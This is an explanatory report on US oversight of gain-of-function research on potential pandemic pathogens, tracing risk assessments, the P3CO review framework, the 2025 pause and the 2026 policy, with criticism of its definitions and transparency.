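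Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2016) divides the study into four parts: accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits. The analysis of accidents was the most mathematical and used fault trees, which trace the combinations of mistakes and equipment failures that could let a virus out. A branching-process model, which follows infections from person to person, can estimate how often an escape dies out by itself, and an epidemic model can estimate the damage when it does not. The firm also calculated the risk from earthquakes. Its analysis of theft and misuse was only partly quantitative, because there is no record like that of accidents from which to predict what a thief or terrorist will do.

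Gryphon compared enhanced viruses with unmodified ones. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the slides of the study's principal investigator, put the word "change" in capitals to stress that the aim was to find how much the modification added to the risk. The attraction of this is easy to see in a simplified form. Let *a* be the chance that a laboratory accident infects someone, *s* the chance that the infection spreads widely, and *d* the number of deaths if it does. With the subscript 1 for the enhanced virus and 0 for the unmodified one:

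relative risk = (*a* × *s*₁ × *d*₁) / (*a* × *s*₀ × *d*₀) = (*s*₁ × *d*₁) / (*s*₀ × *d*₀)

If the same people handle both viruses in the same way, then *a*, the number for which Gryphon lacked good data, cancels out. Nobody had reliable records of how often laboratory workers make mistakes or how often a mistake leads to an infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked the CDC to sort its existing accident reports by biosafety level so that others could calculate proper rates. The cancellation is only approximate, because a virus that spreads more easily may also infect the worker more easily, and a laboratory may take more care with it.

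Relative risk has the same weakness here as marginal risk does for AI models, because both depend on the baseline. Casagrande's slides for the National Academies discussed using the 1918 flu virus as the comparison. A version of H5N1 that spread between people would look enormously riskier than ordinary H5N1, which hardly ever does. The increase might look modest if the baseline were the 1918 virus, which killed tens of millions of people and which scientists had already reconstructed. Neither comparison is wrong, so whoever picks the baseline has a lot of influence over the result.

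The study's most useful finding was that the added risk varied greatly with the starting virus and the trait changed, so "gain-of-function research" was too broad a category to judge as a whole. But a ratio can't show whether the total risk is tolerable, and readers soon used the study to derive absolute figures. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Gryphon's study suggested a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic, and rated deliberate misuse as about as serious a risk. Gryphon's study also suggested that a laboratory outbreak of an unmodified flu virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people.

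Combining the low figures gives 80 expected deaths a year from accidents, and combining the high ones gives 80,000. This calculation is rough because the death tolls are for unmodified viruses. The high end is 1,000 times the low end, nearly as wide a range as Lipsitch and Inglesby got from a short calculation with public data. This model was far more detailed than theirs, but its inputs were still uncertain.

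### Selgelid's ethics paper

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) reviewed the existing arguments and proposed a framework to help the NSABB use the results of the risk study. It noted that published risk estimates varied widely and that risks from malicious people are even harder to estimate than risks from accidents.

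Selgelid's framework included principles such as proportionality between benefits and risks, keeping risks as low as possible, a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and democratic decision-making. Under the framework, a study becomes more acceptable the better it satisfies these principles, with no fixed threshold for passing. This is more realistic than a checklist, but two reviewers could apply the framework to the same experiment and disagree.

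A figure for expected deaths leaves out considerations such as fairness. People who live far from any flu laboratory, in countries with few vaccines, would suffer most in a pandemic and have no say in the funding decision. Expected deaths are also the same for a certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. Some people accept that equivalence, while others think a society should spend more to avoid the second, and accident data cannot settle which of them is right.

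At its January 2016 meeting, the NSABB discussed substantive ethical values, such as avoiding harm and protecting scientific freedom, and procedural ones, such as transparency and public participation. The procedural values were easier to turn into policy, because a government can publish its reasons even when its citizens disagree about acceptable risk.

### The NSABB's recommendations of May 2016

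NSABB's final report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), made seven findings. The first was that gain-of-function studies vary in risk, and that only a small subset, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern", might need additional oversight. Existing policies covered some of this subset but left gaps. The board also found that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, but it did not list these studies.

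To count as research of concern, a study had to be likely to produce a pathogen that would probably both spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. This was narrower than the definition in the pause, which covered work expected to make a flu, SARS or MERS virus either more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. Adapting MERS to sicken mice, for example, would probably no longer count. But the new definition was also broader in that it applied to any pathogen. Both definitions required someone to predict the properties of a pathogen that did not yet exist.

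The board mainly recommended that a panel with varied expertise, at the level of the department and not only the funding agency, review research of concern before the government funded it. Funded projects would then get continuing oversight. The board also advised the government to revise the policy as evidence accumulated, involve other countries, and look for ways to cover privately funded work, which the pause had left out.

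The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's 2016 report set no maximum probability of an escape and no minimum benefit. Reviewers would have to weigh risk against benefit for each proposal, using principles that became the basis of the 2017 criteria. A numerical limit would have been hard to enforce because the available estimates varied so widely that the same experiment could have met the limit on Fouchier's figures but not on Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Without a limit, though, applicants still could not tell in advance how much risk would be acceptable.

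The White House would now lead the writing of the policy that was to replace the pause, according to the NSABB's May meeting summary.

### Criticisms of the review

In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for people without "a clear personal stake in the outcome" to direct the risk assessment. NIH, which funded the paused projects, commissioned and oversaw both the Gryphon study and the ethics paper. The National Academies disclosed that NIH also helped pay for the second National Academies meeting, along with the Wellcome Trust and the MacArthur Foundation.

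Gryphon was an outside contractor and followed guidance that the NSABB had written. The board also debated the results in public, on a panel that included both Inglesby and Fouchier, according to NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*. These arrangements made it hard to hide a bad argument, but NIH still had a conflict of interest because it had a stake in the answer and chose who would do the study. A funder outside the dispute could have commissioned the same work without that conflict.

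Outsiders also had little time to check the study. Klotz (2015), in *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA*, complained of having less than a month to comment on about 1,000 pages before the January meeting, and analysed only the chapter on accidents. He used mostly Gryphon's own numbers to estimate deaths, which the firm's comparative approach did not emphasise. The board accepted comments until its May meeting and even after it adopted its recommendations, but comments sent after that could influence only the White House policy.

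There was more disagreement about the benefits. In January 2016 the NSABB acknowledged that the study had not expressed risks and benefits in comparable terms. The study estimated accident risks in numbers but described benefits mostly in words. Scientists for Science had already objected that discoveries are too unpredictable to weigh. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014, in response to such arguments, that safer research also produces unexpected discoveries, so unpredictability is no reason to prefer dangerous research.

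They were sceptical even of benefits that scientists had already claimed. CDC flu experts reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding that viruses there had mutations identified as warning signs in ferret experiments. This shows that health officials used the research, but not that it improved their decisions, because nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the best-known warning signs but still killed more than 100,000 people.

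Gryphon's instructions required it to compare gain-of-function studies with safer ways of getting the same benefits, which answers the complaint that it ignored alternatives. But Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed a more demanding test, asking what the same money would achieve if the government spent it on other flu research, surveillance or better vaccines. An experiment can be the only way to answer a question and still fail this test, because the question may not be worth the money or the risk. Fouchier, for example, could fairly say that only his kind of experiment could prove that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. His critics replied that governments had been stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments and that the proof had not noticeably changed their plans.

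Professional reaction to the board's drafts was mixed. The American Association of Immunologists' *AAI Comments to NSABB on GOF* (2016), from a society with more than 7,700 members, largely supported the recommendations but raised some concerns.

### What the review settled

The review gave good reasons to treat a small group of experiments separately from the rest, and it identified gaps in the existing rules for these experiments. These findings were enough to design a better restriction than the 2014 pause. They were also a reason to release some of the paused work, since projects that could not plausibly produce a pandemic virus did not need to wait for agreement about the riskier ones.

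The review did not show that the risk of the most dangerous experiments was low or that their benefits exceeded it. Better records could have narrowed the range of accident rates, but they could not have determined how many expected deaths a society should accept in return for knowledge that might prevent a pandemic, or who should make that choice. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt a risk-benefit assessment can ever reliably settle the matter, while others note that people in many fields make such assessments with incomplete data. Both are partly right, because an assessment can rule out bad arguments and show which missing facts matter most, even if it can't settle the decision.

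The most important missing fact was the rate of accidents and human error, and the government did not make collecting it a condition of ending the pause. In March 2025, the Congressional Research Service found that reporting requirements still varied between institutions and that no single repository collected all the data on laboratory incidents.

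## How the pause ended in 2017 and how the new rules worked

The White House acted on the NSABB's 2016 recommendations in January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), described how federal agencies should review experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. An agency that adopted a review procedure consistent with the guidance would "have satisfied the requirements for lifting that agency's moratorium".

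HHS met the condition for ending the pause on 19 December 2017 by issuing its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), usually called the P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight") framework. NIH lifted the pause the same day. In its notice, NIH gave only one reason, that the framework now existed, and made no finding that the research was safe. No agency had to show that laboratory accidents had become rarer, that the experiments were less dangerous than critics feared, or that their benefits exceeded their risks. Scientific American reported that Francis Collins, the NIH director, told reporters the policy was "just a way of regularizing the process", because NIH had continued to fund some of this work through exemptions.

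A review procedure can be a sensible criterion for ending a pause when, as here, the risk varies too much from one experiment to another for a single verdict to cover them all. But the safety of restarting then depended on how well the procedure worked, and nobody had tried it. Thomas Inglesby told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the framework working as intended before the pause ended. Ending the pause before then made little difference for the most dangerous projects, since they still needed a review before they could get funding. It mattered more for any paused project that fell outside the framework's narrower definition, because that project could restart without a review.

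The condition also applied to each agency separately. The Congressional Research Service found that only HHS adopted a review process under the guidance, so on a literal reading the pause never ended at any other agency. This probably had little effect, because no other agency has reported funding such research. The guidance was not binding and came with no extra money. HHS took eleven months to adopt the guidance's principles and copied them almost word for word.

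### What the framework required

The framework covered research that officials could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". It followed the NSABB's recommendation in defining a potential pandemic pathogen as one that was probably both highly transmissible among people and highly virulent, meaning likely to cause serious illness or death. Such a pathogen was enhanced if it resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and neither did pathogens that scientists modified during surveillance or vaccine development.

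HHS reviewers could recommend funding only for a project that met all eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have judged the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The risks are justifiable in comparison with the potential benefits to society.
4. No safer method that is feasible and equally effective can answer the same question.
5. The scientists and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely and respond quickly to accidents.
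6. The scientists will communicate their results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows officials to manage risks and supervise the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion ruled out making a dangerous virus that was unlikely to arise naturally and that nobody would otherwise need to prepare for.

Critics objected most to the third and fourth criteria. Richard Ebright said the third did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks, and called it "insufficient to protect the public." Marc Lipsitch thought applicants could meet the fourth by choosing the right question. If scientists ask whether a particular natural strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the criterion "will always be satisfied". He doubted that the answer was very useful, because every natural strain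 is different. This is a serious flaw, because the reviewers compared ways of answering the applicant's question, but no criterion required them to compare the project with other ways of preparing for a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed that broader comparison in 2014.

The sixth criterion left the problem of publication unsolved. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had served on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, believed scientists could do the work safely but worried about it going ahead before the government had decided who could see the results. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) explained in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* that NIH requires open publication and that journals may require scientists to share their materials. HHS could check the laboratory it was funding, but it had no control over precautions in laboratories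 that later repeated the work.

The framework also allowed HHS and the White House, after consulting four other departments, to release a pathogen from the extra review if new information about its risks or benefits made the review inappropriate. Unlike the condition for ending the pause, this criterion required evidence about the pathogen itself.

### How a proposal moved through the review

A proposal first went through NIH's ordinary peer review. As during the pause, the outside reviewers could flag a proposal, but NIH staff decided whether it met the definition. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, a programme officer made the first check and a committee decided whether to refer the proposal to HHS.

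When the institute referred a proposal to HHS, it included an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. A group of officials, whose expertise was supposed to include biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health, then assessed the proposal against the criteria. The group could recommend funding it, not funding it, or funding it only if the scientists changed some experiments or took additional precautions.

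The funding agency made the final decision and did not have to follow the recommendation. If it chose to fund the research, it wrote any conditions into the award, supervised the scientists, and reported its decision to HHS and the White House. The same agency thus decided both whether a project needed a special review and whether to fund it afterwards. OSTP had encouraged agencies to place the review in an office that did not report to the head of the funding body, and HHS did so, but this made only the review independent.

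### The four projects that HHS reviewed

The HHS group reviewed four projects while the framework was active. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, from the HHS office that coordinated the group, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, gives the outcomes:

| Project | Referred | HHS group's recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH released funds in 2019 |
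| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH released funds in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| A network of flu research and surveillance centres | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other work, until March 2021 |
| Undisclosed | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of the project |

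The first two projects were funded in 2013, but in 2014 NIH withdrew permission for the disputed experiments and redirected the money to other work. The projects came from the Wisconsin and Dutch laboratories that had started the controversy in 2011, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. The pause and the review that followed delayed them by more than four years. Cushman (2019), in *The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study Isn't Going Away*, reported that the Wisconsin experiments could be the basis for an early warning system for flu pandemics, the benefit that Lipsitch and Inglesby had questioned in 2014.

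The group's two rejections in four cases suggest that it did not approve projects automatically. Four cases are too few to show much more, and accounts of the third conflict. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that the group found the third project acceptable with additional precautions. NIH told the auditors that it then funded a revised version that used other methods. According to ASPR, the group found the enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed. Both accounts may describe a recommendation that the scientists change their plans, but outsiders can't check because HHS has not published the review.

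### Unnamed reviewers and unpublished reasons

HHS did not announce the first two approvals. They became public in February 2019, when the news site ScienceInsider reported that a government panel had "quietly approved" the experiments the year before (KFF, *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*). Later that month, Lipsitch and Inglesby protested in the *Washington Post*: "If governments want to fund exceptionally risky science, they should do so openly" (KFF, *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion*).

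Collins replied within a week in a statement (NIH, 2019). He wrote that the reviews were confidential to protect applicants and to let reviewers criticise proposals candidly. He added that the public could look up any project once NIH had funded it, and that HHS intended to link to those it had reviewed. HHS and NIH soon publicised the two projects but did not release the assessments of risk and benefit.

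Inglesby and Lipsitch answered the argument about confidentiality in 2020. They wrote that keeping reviews of ordinary grants private is reasonable because a bad decision only wastes money that could have paid for other science, while one about a pandemic pathogen could harm people everywhere. They wanted HHS to name its reviewers, draw most of them from outside the government, and publish its assessment, including any dissent, before releasing money. They also wanted the NIH director or the health secretary to sign each approval. The NIH director already had to sign off on certain experiments that make microbes resistant to drugs, but it was unclear who had approved the bird flu projects.

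HHS had a stronger case for withholding its reviewers' names than for withholding its reasoning. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The auditors accepted that concern, but noted that HHS could describe the reviewers' qualifications without identifying them. Because of the secrecy, the auditors could not judge whether the group had the expertise it needed. HHS also worried about revealing scientists' ideas to competitors, which justifies removing some technical details from an assessment but not withholding all of it.

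In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS publish information about the group's expertise and how it applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in March 2025. By then the website that had listed the approved projects was no longer active, according to the Congressional Research Service. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, GAO again found in 2026 that HHS did not routinely publish key details about risks and precautions.

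### Projects that nobody referred

There may have been few reviews because research that could produce a pandemic pathogen is rare, or because funding agencies failed to refer some of it. HHS could not tell which was true, because its review group saw only the proposals that agencies sent.

The decision to refer a project depended on what an official could "reasonably anticipate", a phrase the framework did not define. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Officials at HHS and the CDC acknowledged that a clearer standard would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were already well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. That advice was sensible, but it was also evidence that staff needed more guidance than the framework provided.

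Two people could therefore apply the same definition honestly and disagree. The EcoHealth Alliance's bat coronavirus work, which NIH had allowed during the pause, is an example. NIH officials told the auditors that it fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the newly found bat viruses infected people, so the viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens. Some scientists had defended the same project under the pause by arguing that the unmodified virus could already infect human cells. These arguments are compatible, since infecting cells in a dish is not the same as infecting a person. But together they could be used to exempt a virus both because it is not yet dangerous to people and because it can already infect their cells.

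A dispute at Boston University in 2022 exposed other gaps in the rules. Scientists there had combined parts of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19 and tested the hybrid in mice. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that it killed 80% of the mice, compared with 100% for the original strain, though some headlines called it a deadly new creation. An NIH official said the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency first. The university replied that it had paid for them itself and that its safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them.

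Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, thought the experiments met the criteria for departmental review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, did not consider them particularly risky, because the virus was already widespread and had evolved well beyond the strains in the study. Both could be right, since an experiment can need review even if it is likely to be approved. The rules were vague about experiments that scientists thought of after receiving a grant, and officials generally did not apply the rules to them.

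The government had not treated similar work consistently either. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to follow the framework, had also put a hybrid coronavirus into mice. The FDA said its study was exempt because the aim was to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Inglesby objected that the criterion was what the research might produce. He was right, because the framework's definition depended on the pathogen expected to result, not the scientists' purpose.

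These cases show that a low number of referrals was poor evidence of low risk, though they do not show that a pandemic virus escaped review. Officials sometimes learned of relevant work by chance. In 2021, according to GAO, someone at a research institution voluntarily told the CDC about a plan that could have enhanced the COVID-19 virus. The CDC then brought the type of hybrid virus involved under the legally binding rules for dangerous pathogens, which are separate from the P3CO framework. Similarly, if an AI developer decides for itself whether its models have reached a capability threshold, outside reviewers may never hear about the models it judges to be below the threshold.

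The framework did not cover privately funded research. In 2017 OSTP planned to evaluate the new rules within a year of their adoption and then consider extending them to research without federal funding. In January 2020, more than two years after HHS adopted the framework, Inglesby and Lipsitch still described the evaluation as a future event. The bioethicist Nir Eyal told the NSABB in 2023 that the government had never carried out the board's 2016 recommendation to extend oversight to privately funded research.

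### The NSABB's proposals and the virologists' reply

The NSABB began discussing reforms in January 2020, but the pandemic interrupted its work for two years. It presented its findings in January 2023, nine days after GAO published its audit. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), the board considered the review process generally appropriate but the definition too narrow. The framework required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so it could miss one that spread very easily but killed a small percentage of the people it infected. COVID-19 had just shown how much harm such a virus can do. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that 1.1% of US cases were fatal, far below the rate for H5N1.

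The board proposed that the rules cover pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, virulent, or both, if they were also likely to pose a severe threat to public health or national security. It wanted scientists and their institutions to look for such research themselves before and during a project. It also repeated its call for equal oversight of all research in the United States, whoever paid for it.

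Its most disputed proposal was to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and create a fast review for urgent cases. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, warned that more regulation would slow the tracking of H5N1, which was already straining surveillance systems. Inglesby had argued in 2017 that a pathogen created for surveillance is as dangerous as the same pathogen created for any other reason. The wording of the exemption supports him, because collecting and sequencing natural viruses does not enhance them and so would have been outside the framework even without an exemption. The exemption made a difference only when scientists had made a virus more transmissible or more virulent, which is when a review was most useful. A rule that clearly excluded routine surveillance could address Lakdawala's concern.

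Other virologists objected to the wider definition. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued that a reasonable expectation of transmissibility was too subjective a standard and assumed more knowledge than scientists have. GAO had criticised the same vagueness nine days earlier, but it worried that officials would fail to refer dangerous projects, while Gronvall expected them to refer too many harmless ones. Broadening the definition without clarifying the standard would lead officials to refer more of the dangerous projects but also more harmless ones. Mark Denison, a board member, agreed that the draft might be too broad and noted that it had no quick way to exclude harmless work.

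The day before the meeting, 150 virologists had published a commentary warning that cumbersome rules "could leave humanity more vulnerable to future disease outbreaks" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Arizona State University, told the board that the existing system was highly effective, that the response to COVID-19 had relied on earlier research done safely, and that delays would hurt young scientists most. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the board when the pause ended, told NPR in 2017 that the pause might have "delayed vital research", with lasting effects on the field, though he also thought the extra scrutiny could improve safety.

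These harms to research are plausible, but nobody has measured them. The departmental review can't have delayed many projects, because it had handled only three by the time of the meeting. Most of the harm probably came from the pause, from uncertainty about the rules, and from experiments that scientists decided not to propose. The evaluation that OSTP planned in 2017 was supposed to examine the effects on research, and its results would have helped both sides.

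The board voted unanimously to accept the report with some clarifications, including more emphasis on review by scientists and their institutions. NIH announced in March 2023 that the final version had gone to the health secretary (*Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board*).

### The policy of May 2024

The White House took another 14 months to turn the board's advice into a policy. It asked for public comments in September 2023 through OSTP's *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023). The American Society for Microbiology replied that reviews should start with the scientists and institutions closest to the work, and that agencies had to give them clear and consistent guidance.

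OSTP issued the new policy in May 2024. It was to replace both the P3CO rules and the older policies on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse. The policy had two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service. Category 1 covered dual-use research on a longer list of pathogens and toxins than before, and the research institution and the funding agency supervised this work. Category 2 covered research on enhanced pandemic pathogens and added a review by the funding agency's parent department, if the agency had one.

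The Category 2 definition was broader than the 2017 definition. A pathogen still had to be capable of wide and uncontrollable spread, but it only had to be likely to cause moderate disease. Experiments that could help a pathogen overcome existing immunity now counted if the result might seriously threaten public health or national security. Guidance issued with the policy explained the phrase "reasonably anticipated" and generally excluded surveillance from Category 2, but only if scientists did not modify the pathogen in ways that could make it a pandemic threat.

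These changes addressed several complaints about the P3CO framework. However, the policy still applied only to federally funded research, and it was unclear how much agencies would publish about their reviews. It was due to take effect in May 2025, the same month an executive order began the second pause.

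## The second US pause on gain-of-function research, from 2025

The second pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The COVID-19 pandemic had made gain-of-function research a political issue, and two critics of the research, Jay Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., were now NIH director and health secretary. Both had asserted that such research created the virus in Wuhan, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). The origin of the virus is still in dispute, and the order did not explicitly blame a laboratory. Its stated complaints were that the Biden administration had supervised dangerous experiments in the US too loosely and had funded research in China and other countries with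 little oversight.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, and research institutions had already prepared for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes. The government therefore abandoned it before anyone could learn whether it would fix the weaknesses of the P3CO framework.

### What the order required

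The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that makes it more harmful or more transmissible. The work had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences" and had to seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent or toxin more harmful
2. weakening useful immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to medical or agricultural treatments, or harder to detect
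4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

This definition was much broader than the 2014 one, which covered three kinds of virus, and the 2017 one, which covered only likely pandemic pathogens. Many ordinary experiments on bacteria could produce one of the seven outcomes, so its scope depended heavily on the phrase "significant societal consequences", which the order did not define.

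The order directed OSTP to write guidance for suspending federally funded work of this kind "at least until" a new policy was complete. Agencies could make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP. Federal funding was to end, rather than pause, for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in other countries without adequate oversight. It was also to end for other life-science research in those countries if the research could reasonably threaten public health or security. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave China and Iran as examples of countries of concern.

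OSTP had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research, with a proposal for any legislation the strategy needed.

The penalties were heavier than those in the earlier rules. A scientist or institution that broke the rules could immediately lose current federal funding and be ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years, and the government could hold an employer responsible for a grant recipient's violation. Grant recipients also had to agree that their compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A false assurance could therefore lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant.

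### The suspensions and the dispute over the list

NIH stopped accepting applications for such research on 7 May. Six weeks later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the rest. It gave grant holders 12 days, until 30 June, to search their own work for projects that NIH had missed. NIH also refused to consider requests for exceptions, although the order allowed them.

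In July NIH suspended at least 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Twelve of those were included because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. In a letter to the White House, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

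NIH has confirmed part of what the critics alleged about the selection. In a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said staff at its infectious disease institute, NIAID, had listed the projects that might meet the definition and then "inappropriately" removed those they judged didn't meet it. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, leaving the final decision on each project to the forthcoming policy. The Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, said this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the pause that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

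Pausing doubtful cases first and judging them later makes sense when a short delay does little harm and a mistake could start a pandemic. That reasoning fits the tuberculosis studies poorly, because the bacterium already infects millions of people a year, the staff best placed to judge the experiments had cleared them, and the delay turned out to be long. In a letter to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) said the stop-work orders covered methods that tuberculosis researchers had used safely for more than 40 years.

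Critics of gain-of-function research also disliked the list, because it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, who had praised the order as a "major step", told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have stopped. He accused the NIH officials responsible for virology of nullifying the order by not reporting these projects. The officials may have obstructed the order deliberately, or they may have read an undefined phrase more narrowly than Ebright does. Either way, Memoli's correction could not have added the missing projects, because it restored only those that staff had originally listed.

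Like the P3CO framework, the second pause relied on scientists and programme officers to identify the research it was meant to stop, even though its definition was broader. It seems to have caught a lot of low-risk work while missing some of the experiments that had motivated the order.

### The missed deadline

OSTP did not publish a policy by 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist, had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go in August. He told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay, and said the internal arguments were mostly about how much the public would be able to see and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds.

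The policy came out on 20 July 2026, 321 days late. The suspension was to last at least until the policy was complete, so the scientists whose grants NIH had suspended were held up by a delay they could not control, much as others had been between 2014 and 2017.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits and allows

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced both the 2024 policy and the 2017 guidance behind the P3CO framework. It sorts the research it covers into four categories:

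| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a review body finds that it does not belong in the prohibited category |
| Research in countries of concern, or abroad by institutions or individuals of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to supervise the work |

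In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the earlier P3CO framework, reviewers could approve an experiment that would create a pandemic pathogen if its benefits justified the risk. Now they can approve an experiment only if they conclude that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists must submit a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays out of the prohibited category, and better containment alone is not enough.

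The policy's seven outcomes are nearly the same as the order's, but the sixth now also covers animals and plants. The prohibition applies to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of them and could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy now defines these consequences to include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and losses in agricultural trade. It says research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which calls for a review. But it does not define "substantial risk", so nobody can say in advance how likely an outcome must be to rule out funding.

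A footnote complicates this further by saying that the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the possible harm. The definition of what is banned therefore still includes a risk-benefit judgement. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the result as "a single, clear standard". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would cause confusion, and they seem to be right about this.

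The review procedure is a clearer improvement. Each lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets either gain-of-function definition, and the institution must certify the application. A committee of at least five people at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits of doubtful proposals. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or 30 for emergencies and critical national security work. It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. HHS had no comparable check under the P3CO framework.

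This body is less independent than the policy's term "independent third-party" suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and it only advises the agency that makes the award.

Privately funded research remains mostly outside the rules. Institutions that take federal life-science money must now report their privately funded gain-of-function work each year, but according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is prohibited only if it involves a country, institution or individual of concern. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

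### Whether suspended projects have resumed

Under the published policy, the pause continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, repeated those two conditions and stated that NIH would then lift the suspension and process the flagged projects under the new rules. Some of those projects may never restart, because the review could place them in the prohibited category.

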